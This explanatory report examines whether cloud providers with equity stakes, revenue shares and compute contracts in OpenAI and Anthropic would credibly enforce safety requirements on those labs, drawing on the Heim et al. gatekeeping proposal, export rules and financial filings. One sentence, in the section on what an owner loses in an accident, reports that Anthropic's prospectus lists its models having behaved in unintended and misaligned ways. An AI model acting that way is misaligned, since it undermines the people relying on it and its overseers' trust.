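# How investment stakes and cloud revenue affect whether cloud providers will police frontier AI labs

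## Why cloud providers are proposed as enforcers, and how they are tied to the labs

Cloud companies rent out computers over a network, and the developers of the most capable AI models are among their largest customers. The two developers that matter most here, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are known as frontier labs. Both rent vast amounts of computing power, much of it from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are called hyperscalers because they run cloud data centres at the largest scale. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave also rent to the labs. In this report, "provider" means any of these cloud companies.

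Some proposals for governing AI would have cloud providers check that labs meet their safety requirements, and enforce those requirements if they don't. Safety requirements here are the conditions on training or deploying a model that a law, a contract or a published policy imposes on a lab. Enforcement means refusing, restricting, suspending or ending the lab's computing service. But the hyperscalers also hold shares in the labs and resell the labs' models to their own customers, so they benefit when a lab grows.

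### What a lab rents

A lab needs computing power for training, the long calculation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Both run on AI accelerators, chips that do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The provider supplies the chips, the building, the electricity, the cooling and the network that connects the chips. The lab supplies the code and the data, and uses the machines remotely.

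A 2023 executive order by President Biden set a reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, if the chips did useful work at 34% of their top speed. The total is chips × top speed × utilisation × time. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, it comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is somewhat above the threshold. Few companies can put that much hardware in one place, and a new one cannot do it quickly.

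Computing power looks like a good place to apply rules. A lab's algorithms and data are files, which are easy to copy and hard to count. Heim and colleagues note that because chips are physical, outsiders can detect a large cluster, its owner can exclude a user from it, and anyone with the billing records can measure how much of it a customer has used. The supply of chips is also concentrated among a few companies. Renting chips allows more control than selling them, since a government that restricts chip exports loses most of its control once a chip has shipped, while a provider can cut off access to a rented chip halfway through a project.

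A lab might try to avoid a threshold by splitting one training run among several providers, much as money launderers break a large deposit into small ones. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard. Each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the computing power of the last. If regulators set the threshold just above today's models, a lab would have to split the next one among more than ten providers to stay under it at each, and there are not that many large enough. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the threshold keeping pace with new models and on providers sharing information, because both labs now rent from several providers and no single provider sees all of a lab's usage.

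### The proposal to govern through the cloud

Governments already use private companies as enforcers. Airlines must check passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and banks must know their customers, keep records and act against illicit transfers. A gatekeeper is a private party that can prevent someone else's misconduct by withholding a service or an approval. Heim and colleagues want the companies that rent out computing power to be gatekeepers, and they give them four roles.

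| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody steals a model | Good against opportunists, not against well-resourced and persistent attackers |
| Record keeping | Keep data on who its customers are and how much computing they use | High: providers collect much of this already |
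| Verifying | Check a customer's identity, the type of work it runs and the amount of computing it consumes | Likely for all of these, but checks on the code or training data would require access to them |
| Enforcing | Limit or withdraw computing power from a customer that breaks the rules | High for a whole account, not yet possible for a single model |

In the simplest version, a provider would refuse to supply computing power above a set threshold until the lab proved it had notified the government or obtained an approval. A provider could also slow a suspicious job while it was investigated, pause a training run that had exceeded its permit, or cut off and report the customer. A statute isn't strictly necessary, because providers could write safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce those.

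From billing and network data, a provider can probably tell that a customer is training a very large model and roughly how much computing has gone into it, but not whether the customer ran a required safety test or what the test found. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help, by using special hardware to let a lab prove one fact about its work to the provider without exposing the rest. In 2024 nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. Until they work, a provider will learn of most serious breaches from a regulator, an auditor, the press or the lab itself. The sanction it can most readily apply is suspending the customer's entire account. For a frontier lab, that could shut down products that millions of people use, and the provider would lose all the revenue from the account.

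In their proposal, Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a lab have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when they are the same firm or close partners, because both gain financially from rapid progress in AI. Their examples are Google, which builds data centres for its own models, Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. They add that when a developer runs its own data centres, collusion could weaken both verification and enforcement.

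As remedies, they mostly propose oversight by outside bodies whose income does not depend on the lab's growth. They suggest starting with extra external scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. Later, rules might require providers to stay sufficiently independent of their customers, and a provider that broke them could lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips. They also suggest possibly using antitrust law to limit the partnerships that most encourage collusion.

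However, Heim and colleagues discuss close partnerships in only one paragraph of a forty-page argument, where they worry mainly about false reporting. A provider might report a breach honestly and still not want to cut off one of its biggest customers. Heim and colleagues do not work out how much cutting off that customer would cost the provider, or how the cost would vary with the size of its shareholding or the length of its contracts. They acknowledge that they offer a conceptual model, not a finished policy.

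### What the law requires of providers in late 2026

Under US federal law, no provider appears to have a duty to enforce safety requirements against a lab. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that the Biden order and the rules proposed under it let the government make providers restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity. They found no explicit authority for the government to make a provider stop a training run because the model might be dangerous, and the enforcement powers did not apply to American developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

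The nearest thing to a duty of this kind concerns China. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, released a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 H100s. These are companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau and certain other countries. The rule also covers chips already in foreign data centres if the operator later uses them to serve such customers. Data centres that were serving these customers before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

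So American law can require a company in this supply chain to get a licence or give up a customer. The drafters also anticipated that suppliers might avoid finding out who the end customers are. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers fall under the restriction. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the law presumes that the supplier knew they did, unless the supplier resolves the doubt. This is a useful model for a safety duty, but the rule applies according to who the customer is and where its parent company is based. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the rule does not address whether they test their models properly.

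The legal authority for even this is somewhat uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations, and that it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reported that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported that it was still waiting in the Senate in mid-November.

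Federal legislation on AI safety itself was further off. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the start of December, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. It also reports that a group of business leaders was calling for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which suggests that the government did not yet have that power.

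This answer covers only US federal law. The EU's AI Act and US state AI laws apply mainly to companies that develop and deploy AI, and whether any of their clauses cover cloud providers is a separate question. For now, a provider that cut off a lab on safety grounds would very likely be relying on its contract and its own judgement.

### How the ties grew

Microsoft has the oldest tie. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and their exclusive partnership lasted in some form until 2026 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). They rewrote the terms on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) announced that it held an equity stake (a share of the company's value, with or without votes) of roughly 27%. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion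 of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. More or less in exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing business, according to Pulse 2.0's *Microsoft and OpenAI sign new 135 billion partnership agreement*. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until "AGI", artificial general intelligence, was verified.

That arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced another revision, and Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious* lists its terms:

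- Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and normally gets its products first, but OpenAI may now sell all of them through any cloud.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, without exclusivity.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever happens to the technology. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

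Microsoft thus lost much of its control over where OpenAI does business but kept its financial interest in how much business OpenAI does. This makes Microsoft a weaker potential enforcer, because a sole supplier can stop a lab by refusing to serve it, whereas OpenAI in 2026 could turn to other providers. It already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before the April revision (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

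The cloud providers Amazon and Google were both partners of Anthropic by 2023. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, opened an inquiry into such partnerships. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to list on a stock exchange. Its valuation reached about $2 trillion during the first day's trading, counting stock promised to employees but not yet handed over, and the share price fell back before the close. After the listing, Amazon and Google together held a little over 28% of Anthropic's stock, in a class of shares without votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing.

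Amazon, which backs Anthropic, and Microsoft, which backs OpenAI, have each also made a deal with the lab the other backs. In February 2026 Amazon struck a $50 billion deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft reportedly considered suing over it. In November Microsoft and Google bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). All three hyperscalers now have a financial stake in both labs, through shares, cloud contracts or both, so a disinterested provider of that size would be hard to find.

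The sums matter even to companies this large. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI alone brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. A provider's power to cut off a lab matters only if the threat is credible, meaning that the provider would still find it worth carrying out when the time came. That is uncertain when the provider profits from the lab's growth.

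## Ownership stakes: how a lab's value reaches the provider's accounts

A shareholder gains when the company it partly owns becomes more valuable, even if it receives no dividends and sells no shares. Accounting rules require the shareholder to report some of these gains as profit. The amount and timing depend on the kind of investment, so Microsoft and Amazon can hold similar stakes in a frontier lab and report very different results.

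### From a funding round to a profit figure

While a lab is private, the best evidence of its value is usually a funding round, in which new investors buy shares at an agreed price. When that price is higher than in the previous round, existing shares are worth more on paper. If accounting rules let a provider record the increase, it goes into "other income", a line below operating profit. After a deduction for tax, the gain raises net income and earnings per share, although the provider receives no cash.

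Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion for the quarter to December 2025. About a fifth of that, $7.6 billion, was a net gain from its investments in OpenAI. Operating income, which measures the ordinary business, was $38.3 billion and excluded the gain. In its cash-flow statement, Microsoft subtracted $9.9 billion of gains on investments because it had not received them in cash. That figure is before tax and may include gains on other holdings.

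Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using the equity method, so this gain did not come from simply revaluing its shares at OpenAI's latest price. US rules generally require this method when an investor has significant influence over a company but does not control it. The investor starts with what it paid, then each quarter adds its share of the company's profit or subtracts its share of the loss. OpenAI has lost a great deal of money, so the investment often reduced Microsoft's profit. The reduction was $939 million in the quarter to December 2024 and, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), $3.09 billion in the quarter to September 2025.

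The equity method can still produce a large gain when a lab sells new shares at a high price. Suppose a lab has net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $20 billion, and a provider owns 30%, which its accounts show as $6 billion. New investors pay in $40 billion for a tenth of the enlarged company. The provider's holding falls to 27%, but the lab's net assets rise to $60 billion, so the holding is now worth $16.2 billion in the provider's accounts. The provider records a gain of $10.2 billion, although it has done nothing. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 very probably affected Microsoft's accounts in this way.

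Microsoft's net gain from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026 was $207 million, according to Xinhua, or about 0.6% of Microsoft's net income. Yet OpenAI was by then reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. That was about two and a half times its value a year earlier. Microsoft's reported gains are therefore a poor guide to how much it stands to gain or lose from OpenAI.

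Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, instead report changes in the fair value of their Anthropic shares, an estimate of what a buyer would pay. For shares in a private company, US rules allow an investor to keep the old figure until a similar share changes hands, so the gains come in jumps. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from marking up its holdings after a funding round.

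That was probably not Amazon's biggest quarter. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon gained $62.9 billion on private investments over the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. At least one of the later quarters must have produced a gain of roughly $20 billion or more. Lichtenberg also reports a $117 billion unrealised gain on Alphabet's private stake, but this may have built up over a longer period, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

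### Convertible notes

Amazon and Google made much of their investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares at a fixed price. The notes therefore gain value as the share price rises. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, their second day of trading (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). At that price, a $1 billion note that converts at $5.05 would become 198 million shares worth about $17.6 billion, and one that converts at $2.09 would become shares worth about $42.5 billion.

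For now, Amazon gains and loses from its Anthropic notes almost exactly as if it held the shares. A note is safer in principle, because its holder can ask for the loan back if the shares do badly. But Anthropic's share price would have to fall by 94% before repayment was worth more to the holder of a $5.05 note, and a company in that much trouble might not be able to repay.

While an investor holds a convertible note as an available-for-sale investment, increases in its value are normally recorded in a separate part of shareholders' equity, not in profit. When the investor converts the note, the accumulated gain moves into profit. This helps explain why Amazon's first-quarter gain followed both a funding round and the conversion of some of its notes.

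Anthropic has to record the other side of the same contract. Its liability grows as the notes gain value, so it took a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic reported an enormous loss because its own stock had gone up. Outsiders can use the charge to see how much value the noteholders have gained, but they can learn very little from it about whether the business is losing money.

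Now that Anthropic's shares trade on an exchange, Amazon and Alphabet will very probably value their stakes at the market price at the end of each quarter. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and fell to $88.91 a day later. The drop cut the value of Amazon's stake by about $16 billion, nearly as much as Amazon had gained from Anthropic in the whole first quarter.

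These rules affect how soon a provider would report the cost of enforcement. If Amazon suspended Anthropic's service and Anthropic's share price halved, Amazon would have to report a huge loss that same quarter. Microsoft would report its share of OpenAI's extra losses as they occurred, and would have to write down the investment only if there was a lasting fall in its value below the figure in the accounts. However, Microsoft also publishes an adjusted profit that excludes OpenAI, and investors can easily exclude Anthropic from Amazon's profit. A sensible board would care more about the value of the stake than about when the loss was reported.

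### How big the stakes are

In the last amended filing before the listing, dated 17 November 2026, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was 14.7% and Google's was 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable. Amazon's would be 23.8% if it converted all its notes. Lichtenberg takes slightly lower figures from the final prospectus, with Amazon at 14.6%, or 23.6% after conversion, and Google at 13.4%. The figures probably fell because Anthropic changed the offering at the last minute. It sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, which diluted existing holdings. It also priced them at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, so the $10 billion that Google spent in the private sale alongside the listing bought fewer shares.

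Other reports give figures that are further off, mostly because they divide by a different number of shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* put Amazon's stake at roughly 9% in October. That figure was "fully diluted", meaning it counted shares the company has promised but not yet issued, and it apparently left out Amazon's remaining notes. The first-day closing price valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding and at $1.75 trillion fully diluted, which implies about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are about 15% of the smaller number and 11% of the larger. Before Anthropic published its filing, journalists also estimated the stakes from Amazon's own accounts, and in June Fortune could only place Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens.

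Microsoft's latest announced share of OpenAI is roughly 27%, from October 2025. Xataka's *OpenAI ya supone el 11% de los ingresos de Microsoft* values the stake at about $135 billion, which matches the October terms and implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft's market value was then about $4 trillion. The table compares each stake with the market value of the company that owns it. The Anthropic rows use the $88.91 share price and the market values that Asianet Newsable gives for 16 November, $2.79 trillion for Amazon and $3.49 trillion for Alphabet.

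| Stake | Share of the lab | Value of the stake | Share of the owner's market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI, October 2025 | about 27% | about $135 billion | about 3% |
| Amazon in Anthropic, November 2026 | 14.6% | about $172 billion | about 6% |
| Amazon in Anthropic, if all its notes converted | 23.6% | about $309 billion | about 11% |
| Google in Anthropic, November 2026 | 13.4% | about $157 billion | about 4.5% |

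The Microsoft row is out of date and probably too low. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth about $337 billion, or 8% to 11% of Microsoft's own value of $3 trillion to $4 trillion. The true figure may be lower, because any shares OpenAI has issued since October 2025 will have reduced Microsoft's percentage unless Microsoft bought enough to keep its 27%.

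These sums are large in dollars. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, as Lichtenberg reports, so it has made more than nine times its money on the shares alone. But Amazon and Alphabet are so big that they could survive losing everything they hold in Anthropic. When Alphabet's share price fell by 4.1% on 16 November, in a general sell-off of technology stocks, its shareholders lost nearly as much in one day as they would if Google's Anthropic shares became worthless.

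A hyperscaler that owns shares in a lab could still afford to enforce a safety requirement, but doing so might cost it tens of billions of dollars, and its directors would have to explain the decision to their own shareholders.

A provider that owns shares in both labs would get some of this money back, because many of Anthropic's customers would move to OpenAI if Anthropic went offline, and vice versa. Microsoft has a direct interest in both. Anthropic's October filing already described Microsoft as an investor, Hindustan Times reported, and Microsoft bought shares in the private sale the following month. Owning part of both labs wouldn't help, though, if investors reacted by selling shares in AI companies in general.

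### Money without votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, which the company issues mainly to its business partners. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public buys, but no votes except where the law requires them. Owning a seventh of Anthropic through Class N shares therefore doesn't bring the say in how the company is run that a stake of that size usually would. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer of Amazon's shares could gain votes that Amazon can't use itself.

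Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust control the company, rather than its cloud investors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Amazon has no board seat and no right to send an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

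Both investors also accepted ownership caps of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, as Infobae reports. Amazon can convert its notes only while it stays within its cap, and it chose not to waive the cap for the listing. It's unclear how Amazon's 14.6% stake fits with a 12% cap, but the cap may be based on the fully diluted share count, on which Amazon has about 11%.

The cap limits how many shares Amazon can hold, but it does little to limit how much Amazon could gain or lose from its investment in Anthropic. Asianet Newsable calculates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. With the notes included, the figure is closer to $3.5 billion. A regulator that looked only at votes or at the capped stake would miss nearly half of Amazon's financial interest.

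An investor can gain influence through its contracts as well as its shares. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report, Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted on important decisions, access to confidential technical and business information, and some power to restrict or approve what the labs did. The terms they examined predate OpenAI's two renegotiations with Microsoft and Anthropic's listing, so some of these rights may have changed or lapsed.

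Information rights could be very useful to a cloud provider trying to police a lab, because technical information might reveal what billing records can't, such as whether the lab ran a required safety test. Consultation rights let the provider object before a model goes on sale. A right of consent is stronger still if it covers safety decisions. But investors usually ask for such rights to protect their money, for example by blocking a sale of the lab to a competitor, and a right to veto a merger doesn't let the provider stop a reckless release.

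Having so few votes leaves a provider with awkward options if it is worried about safety. An ordinary large shareholder could vote against directors or push for a new chief executive. Amazon can complain privately or use whatever its contracts allow, and beyond that its main threat is to interrupt the computing service. It also can't sell its shares quickly, because according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, it will have to hold them for between six months and a year after the listing.

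Anthropic acknowledges this conflict in its prospectus, where, Lichtenberg reports, it describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Its concern there is mainly that the three might favour their own models or learn its business secrets. Those are reasons for a provider to be too hard on a lab. A provider that sells a competing model might even welcome an excuse to suspend Anthropic, although its other incentives point towards leniency.

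### Investments that arrive in instalments

Investors often promise money in stages and release each stage when the company reaches an agreed milestone, and two of Anthropic's agreements work this way. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract. Zinner reports that $20 billion was still available under Google's agreement by the time of the listing, and that Google's purchase of shares in the private sale cut this to $10 billion.

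Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to a computing-capacity milestone. Accounts differ on who has to reach the milestones. NDTV Profit says Anthropic must meet them. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reads Amazon's quarterly report as saying that the money becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing power. The second reading seems more natural because Amazon builds and runs the data centres, but the capacity units in the published contract are blacked out.

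A revenue target rewards a lab for selling more, sooner. If Anthropic were a few weeks short of a target and its safety team wanted to delay a new model for more testing, the delay would cost Anthropic sales and might also put billions of dollars of investment at risk. The contract creates this pressure without any action by Google. If Google suspended Anthropic's service over a breach, Anthropic could also miss the target, and so lose its computing power and its funding together. Anthropic would therefore have more reason to fear a suspension, but the suspension would also do more damage to the value of Google's stake in Anthropic.

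A capacity milestone mainly rewards expansion. If Amazon must deliver the capacity, withholding computing power from Anthropic would also delay the point at which Amazon could put in more money. Amazon would want to lend early if it expected to convert its notes at a good price, but it might welcome the delay if it had become nervous about AI.

The milestones that Rijo and NDTV Profit describe concern revenue and computing capacity, but an investor could also release an instalment only after an independent auditor confirmed that a lab had completed its safety tests. This would give a provider a much milder sanction than cutting off the service, since it could withhold one payment while customers kept using the lab's products.

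### What an owner loses in an accident

Owning part of a lab also gives a provider a reason to want the lab to be safe. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster and the company's shares became worthless, Amazon would lose about $172 billion, or $309 billion counting its notes. A provider that only rented out computers would lose a customer, and might find another for the same machines. According to Mint, the first of the 88 risk factors that Anthropic's prospectus lists for investors is that its models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways. By this reasoning, the providers with the largest stakes have the most to gain from catching a dangerous breach early, and equity ought to make them better gatekeepers.

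This is probably right for some breaches. If Amazon learned that Anthropic would very likely ruin itself by releasing a new model, Amazon would have a strong reason to step in. But a shareholder normally can't lose more than its investment. If the release cost the public $2 trillion, Amazon's loss as an investor would still be no more than about $309 billion. So Amazon would accept some risks that the public, which bears the rest of the damage, would not.

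Enforcement also costs an owner money. Suspending a lab's service would almost certainly lower the lab's value immediately, while the accident the provider feared might never happen. A larger stake increases the provider's loss from either event in the same proportion, so we can't predict from the size of the stake alone whether a provider would act. That depends on how likely the accident is, how much damage the suspension would do and what else the provider would lose.

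A part-owner's concern about publicity also works against safety. After many breaches, much of the fall in a lab's value would come from customers and investors finding out. A part-owner therefore has a good reason to tell the lab privately to fix the problem, and an equally good reason to keep quiet about it. Suspending a frontier lab's account would be one of the most public steps a provider could take, because millions of people would notice within minutes.

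## Cloud revenue, resale fees and backlog

A provider that suspended a lab would probably lose money on its shares, and it would also lose sales. The labs already pay the hyperscalers tens of billions of dollars a year and have promised them far more. Four streams of money matter here:

- Labs pay for the computing power they use.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of its own revenue.
- Cloud companies sell the labs' models to their own customers and keep a fee on each sale.
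- Labs have signed contracts for computing power that providers will supply in later years. Companies call this future revenue their backlog, and report it as "remaining performance obligations".

### OpenAI as Microsoft's customer

Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, counting both computing and the revenue share, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators. Microsoft disclosed the figure because it uses the equity method for its stake, which makes OpenAI a "related party" under accounting rules. It used the same method in earlier years but had never published the figure before. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, suggested that the timing may be related to OpenAI's plans to list its shares, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*.

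Microsoft would lose real income if its revenue from OpenAI stopped. By June 2026 it had put $11.9 billion into OpenAI in total, about half of what it earned from OpenAI in the latest year alone. At least half of that year's revenue, and probably nearly all of it, therefore came from OpenAI's customers and other investors. In the early years, Microsoft may well have been getting mostly its own money back, as some critics suspect. The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* argues that OpenAI spent a substantial part of Microsoft's investment on Azure.

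The loss looks larger or smaller depending on what we divide it by. The first three rows below use figures from Microsoft's annual report, and the last uses a Bloomberg estimate described by The Next Web.

| Part of Microsoft | Revenue, year to June 2026 | OpenAI's $24.1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | $331.8 billion | 7% |
| Microsoft Cloud, which includes online office software | $214.4 billion | 11% |
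| Intelligent Cloud, the division that contains Azure | $137.8 billion | 17% |
| AI products and services | about $34 billion (estimate) | about 70% |

The two middle percentages are upper limits, because Microsoft does not disclose whether it books all of OpenAI's payments in those parts of the business. The 70% figure is also uncertain, because Microsoft has disclosed its total AI sales only twice and Bloomberg assumed they kept growing at the 123% rate Microsoft reported in March. If they grew faster, OpenAI's share was smaller.

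The 7% figure suggests that Microsoft could easily survive without OpenAI. The 70% figure is more relevant to whether Microsoft would still have a large and growing AI business to show its investors, and it probably wouldn't. Someone arguing that Microsoft can afford to enforce safety requirements will quote the 7%, and someone arguing that it can't will quote the 70%. Both could be right, because a company's managers can be very afraid of a bad year even when it is in no danger of bankruptcy.

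OpenAI is also becoming more important to Microsoft. It brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter over the previous financial year. Microsoft's total revenue that quarter was about $14.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Even if OpenAI was already paying $6 billion in the September 2025 quarter, which is unlikely, the increase of about $4 billion would account for more than 25% of Microsoft's growth.

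OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September for services already supplied, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That is about two months of payments, and Microsoft might find it harder to collect from a customer it had just cut off. Infobae also reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24%, which would be worth about $300 billion at the valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking.

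### OpenAI's revenue share

Microsoft doesn't publish how much of the $10 billion was rent for computers and how much was its share of OpenAI's revenue. TechCrunch has reported that the share is 20%, but neither company has confirmed this. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* cites an earlier TechCrunch report, based on leaked documents, that Microsoft received $865.8 million from the revenue-sharing arrangement in the first nine months of 2025. That was a net figure, probably after subtracting what Microsoft then paid OpenAI. OpenAI has grown a lot since, so the current amount is likely much higher.

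If the rate is 20%, Microsoft receives $2 billion for every $10 billion of OpenAI's sales. The revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to earn, whereas earning rent requires it to build and run data centres. Losing a dollar of revenue share therefore reduces Microsoft's profit more than losing a dollar of rent would in the long run.

OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its sales revenue, and Microsoft would presumably keep collecting that share if OpenAI moved its work from Azure to Amazon or Google. This makes it cheaper for Microsoft to end the relationship gradually. But a sudden suspension that took ChatGPT offline would stop the sales, and Microsoft would lose its share of them as well as OpenAI's cloud fees.

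The cap could reduce even that loss. If OpenAI were on course to reach the cap in 2028, for example, a month offline would slightly delay Microsoft's money, but Microsoft would still receive all of it before the arrangement ends in 2030. If OpenAI is not going to reach the cap by 2030, Microsoft would never recover its share of that month's lost revenue. So Microsoft may have less to gain from OpenAI's growth than a 20% royalty suggests.

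### Fees for reselling models

Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy access to Claude through their cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, these sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that sales through Amazon and Google alone already made up 47% in 2025.

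Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), so about $7.8 billion came through the cloud companies. Over the same period, Anthropic paid its "channel partners", a group that includes the cloud companies, $2.7 billion more than a year earlier. The increase equals about 35 cents for each dollar of cloud sales, whereas Reuters calculated 16 cents for 2025. Either the cloud companies' cut has roughly doubled or much of the money went to other partners, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published totals.

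These fees are small for the hyperscalers. Business Today (2026) reports that the three companies' cloud businesses together took in $126 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Even if they received the whole $2.7 billion, that would be a little over 1% of their cloud revenue for the half-year.

A provider would have more reason to worry about the customers who buy Claude this way. Bedrock is the Amazon service that sells access to Claude and other models, and Amazon (2026) announced that the largest American companies were spending nearly seven times as much on it as a year before. Many of these companies have presumably built Claude into their own products. If Amazon suspended Anthropic's entire account, those products might stop working, and the companies would complain to Amazon. But Bedrock also sells OpenAI's models, so Amazon could offer customers a replacement and keep some of the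 revenue. Losing one lab would therefore be easier for a provider that sells several labs' models than for a provider that sells only one lab's.

Providers can also remove a model from their marketplaces, which is a milder sanction than suspending an account. Amazon, for example, could stop selling one Claude model through Bedrock while still supplying Anthropic with computing power. If all three hyperscalers did this with Anthropic's main models, they could disrupt nearly half of its revenue without shutting down the company. Customers could still buy the models directly from Anthropic, so this would work better as a financial penalty than as a way to keep a dangerous model out of use.

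Anthropic depends on the hyperscalers at least as much as they depend on it. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's minimum commitments are $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic told investors in its filing that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming". A lab this dependent on its providers has a strong reason to fix a safety problem before they act on it.

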